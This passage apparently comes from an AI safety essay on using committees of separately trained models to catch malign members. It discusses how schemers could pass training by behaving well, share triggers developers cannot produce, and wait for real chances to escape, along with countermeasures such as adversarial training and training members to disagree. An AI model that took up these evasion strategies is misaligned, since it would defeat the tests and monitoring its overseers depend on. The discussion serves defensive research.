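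A committee can exploit this pattern, because a few extra runs would very probably include a good one. But five runs give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. One failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. For a failure tolerance of 1%, the user would need one member if the true rate is at the low end of that range and 14 if it is at the high end.

Hubinger's claim therefore seems right for familiar inputs and doubtful for unfamiliar ones, at least in these small models. The experiments measured visible errors on tests that people could write down, not scheming. A malign model's trigger is an unfamiliar input too, so runs might differ in how they respond to it. But all the runs could share a trigger, just as all 100 BERT models failed on passive sentences.

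### Changing the data and the tasks

McCoy and colleagues suggest that developers could make good generalisation more consistent by using models with stronger built-in preferences between possible solutions, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) likewise links the differences between runs to the training data and to a preference for simple solutions. If that is right, developers can change p itself instead of only training more members.

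In a video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent had to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Placing the coin at a random location in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, who cites the experiment, stressed that this fix was not guaranteed to work, since the agent could have learned some bizarre rule that also fit the new episodes.

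The fix worked because the two goals led to different behaviour in the new episodes, so the agent lost reward when it ran past the coin. Another commenter replied that scheming was far beyond this agent's abilities. A capable schemer would collect the coin in every training episode, wherever it was. More varied data would then remove models with visible faults but leave the schemers.

Timing may therefore matter. Before a model understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide an unwanted goal, and training penalises the goal whenever it lowers reward. Carlsmith suggests intensive adversarial training during this period, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave. He admits that it is hard to tell when a model begins to understand its situation, and that the unwanted goal may appear only afterwards.

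Carlsmith also suggests training on shorter tasks, which are less likely to produce long-term goals. Another idea is to make scheming harder. A schemer has to keep working out whether it is in training and whether it has a real chance to escape. Developers could put it under time pressure, require it to reason in notes that people can read, and make real opportunities hard to distinguish from traps. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning already hurts a schemer's performance more than having a simpler goal helps it.

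Demski is less confident that penalising slow models helps. A standard way to combine length and speed counts each doubling of running time as one extra bit. Suppose a malign model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one but takes 10% longer to run. The extra time adds only 0.14 bits, so the penalty would have to be more than 700 times as heavy to cancel the 100 bits. Even then, Demski notes, a model could spread the extra computation over a long period. A traffic control system, for example, runs for years, so it has plenty of time to prepare.

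### Using several methods

Dividing a committee between two training methods helps most when only one of them can produce a benign model and nobody knows which. Suppose one method yields a benign model 2% of the time and the other never does. If all 460 members come from one method picked at random, the chance of having no benign member is about 50%. With 230 members from each, that chance falls below 1%.

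The training methods have to differ in whatever determines whether a model turns out benign, so varying the objectives may help more than buying models from different companies. For example, a company could train some committee members to imitate careful clerks and others to predict which payments an auditor would later reject. A model that learned to please the clerks would then have no special advantage under the second objective. But models in both groups could still learn to behave well only until they had an opportunity to misbehave.

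### Training members to disagree

A more direct approach is to train the members to differ. They all learn from the same labelled examples, but each also gets a reward for disagreeing with the others on unlabelled inputs. In the video game, these could be levels with the coin in different places. One agent might then learn to run to the right and the other to go to the coin. The referee needs to label only one such level to show which agent learned the intended goal.

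Kosoy suggested a related method in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. For each prediction, the user trains a second model to make the opposite prediction, then compares how long the two models take to train or how large their parameters are. If the opposite prediction is almost as easy to learn, the training data do not determine which prediction is right, and the committee should query.

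Disagreement among members works well when only a few simple rules fit the training data. Suppose instead that the data leave ten yes-or-no questions in the pool open, and that every combination of answers is equally plausible. If two members disagree on all ten, each question is answered correctly by one member, but the chance that either member is right about all ten is 2 in 1,024. Under the unanimity rule, the first query removes one of them, and the other answers the remaining nine questions alone. The user would need 1,024 members, one for each combination, to be certain that one is right about all ten.

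Pressure to disagree can also make a good training recipe produce bad models. If the first member is already right, a second member can disagree with it on a yes-or-no question only by being wrong. Training can easily produce such a member. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues in which ordinary training produced a classifier with 98.5% accuracy on new data. The poisoned networks, trained to do badly on other data, also fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. They were usually close to the good network in parameter space.

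A user who trains for disagreement should therefore expect a lower share of benign members when ordinary training works well. This tradeoff may be acceptable under the unanimity rule, but it is a bad one for consensus sampling, which needs a safe majority.

The reward for disagreement also applies only to inputs in the pool. Malign members can differ on harmless questions there and still all approve the same theft when they see a trigger that the developers could not produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Testing would not reveal this, because the committee would look diverse in every test.

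However, if the pressure does make malign members depart on different inputs, the committee gains some protection even without a benign member. Suppose all 64 members are malign but each has its own trigger. When the first one departs, the other 63 still give the right answer, so the committee queries and removes it. The same happens to the next 62. Only the last member can do harm, because no other member is left to disagree with it. If all 64 had the same trigger, they would all approve the theft.

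A few caught departures are a good reason to retire the committee rather than wait until one member is left, because the remaining members may also be malign.
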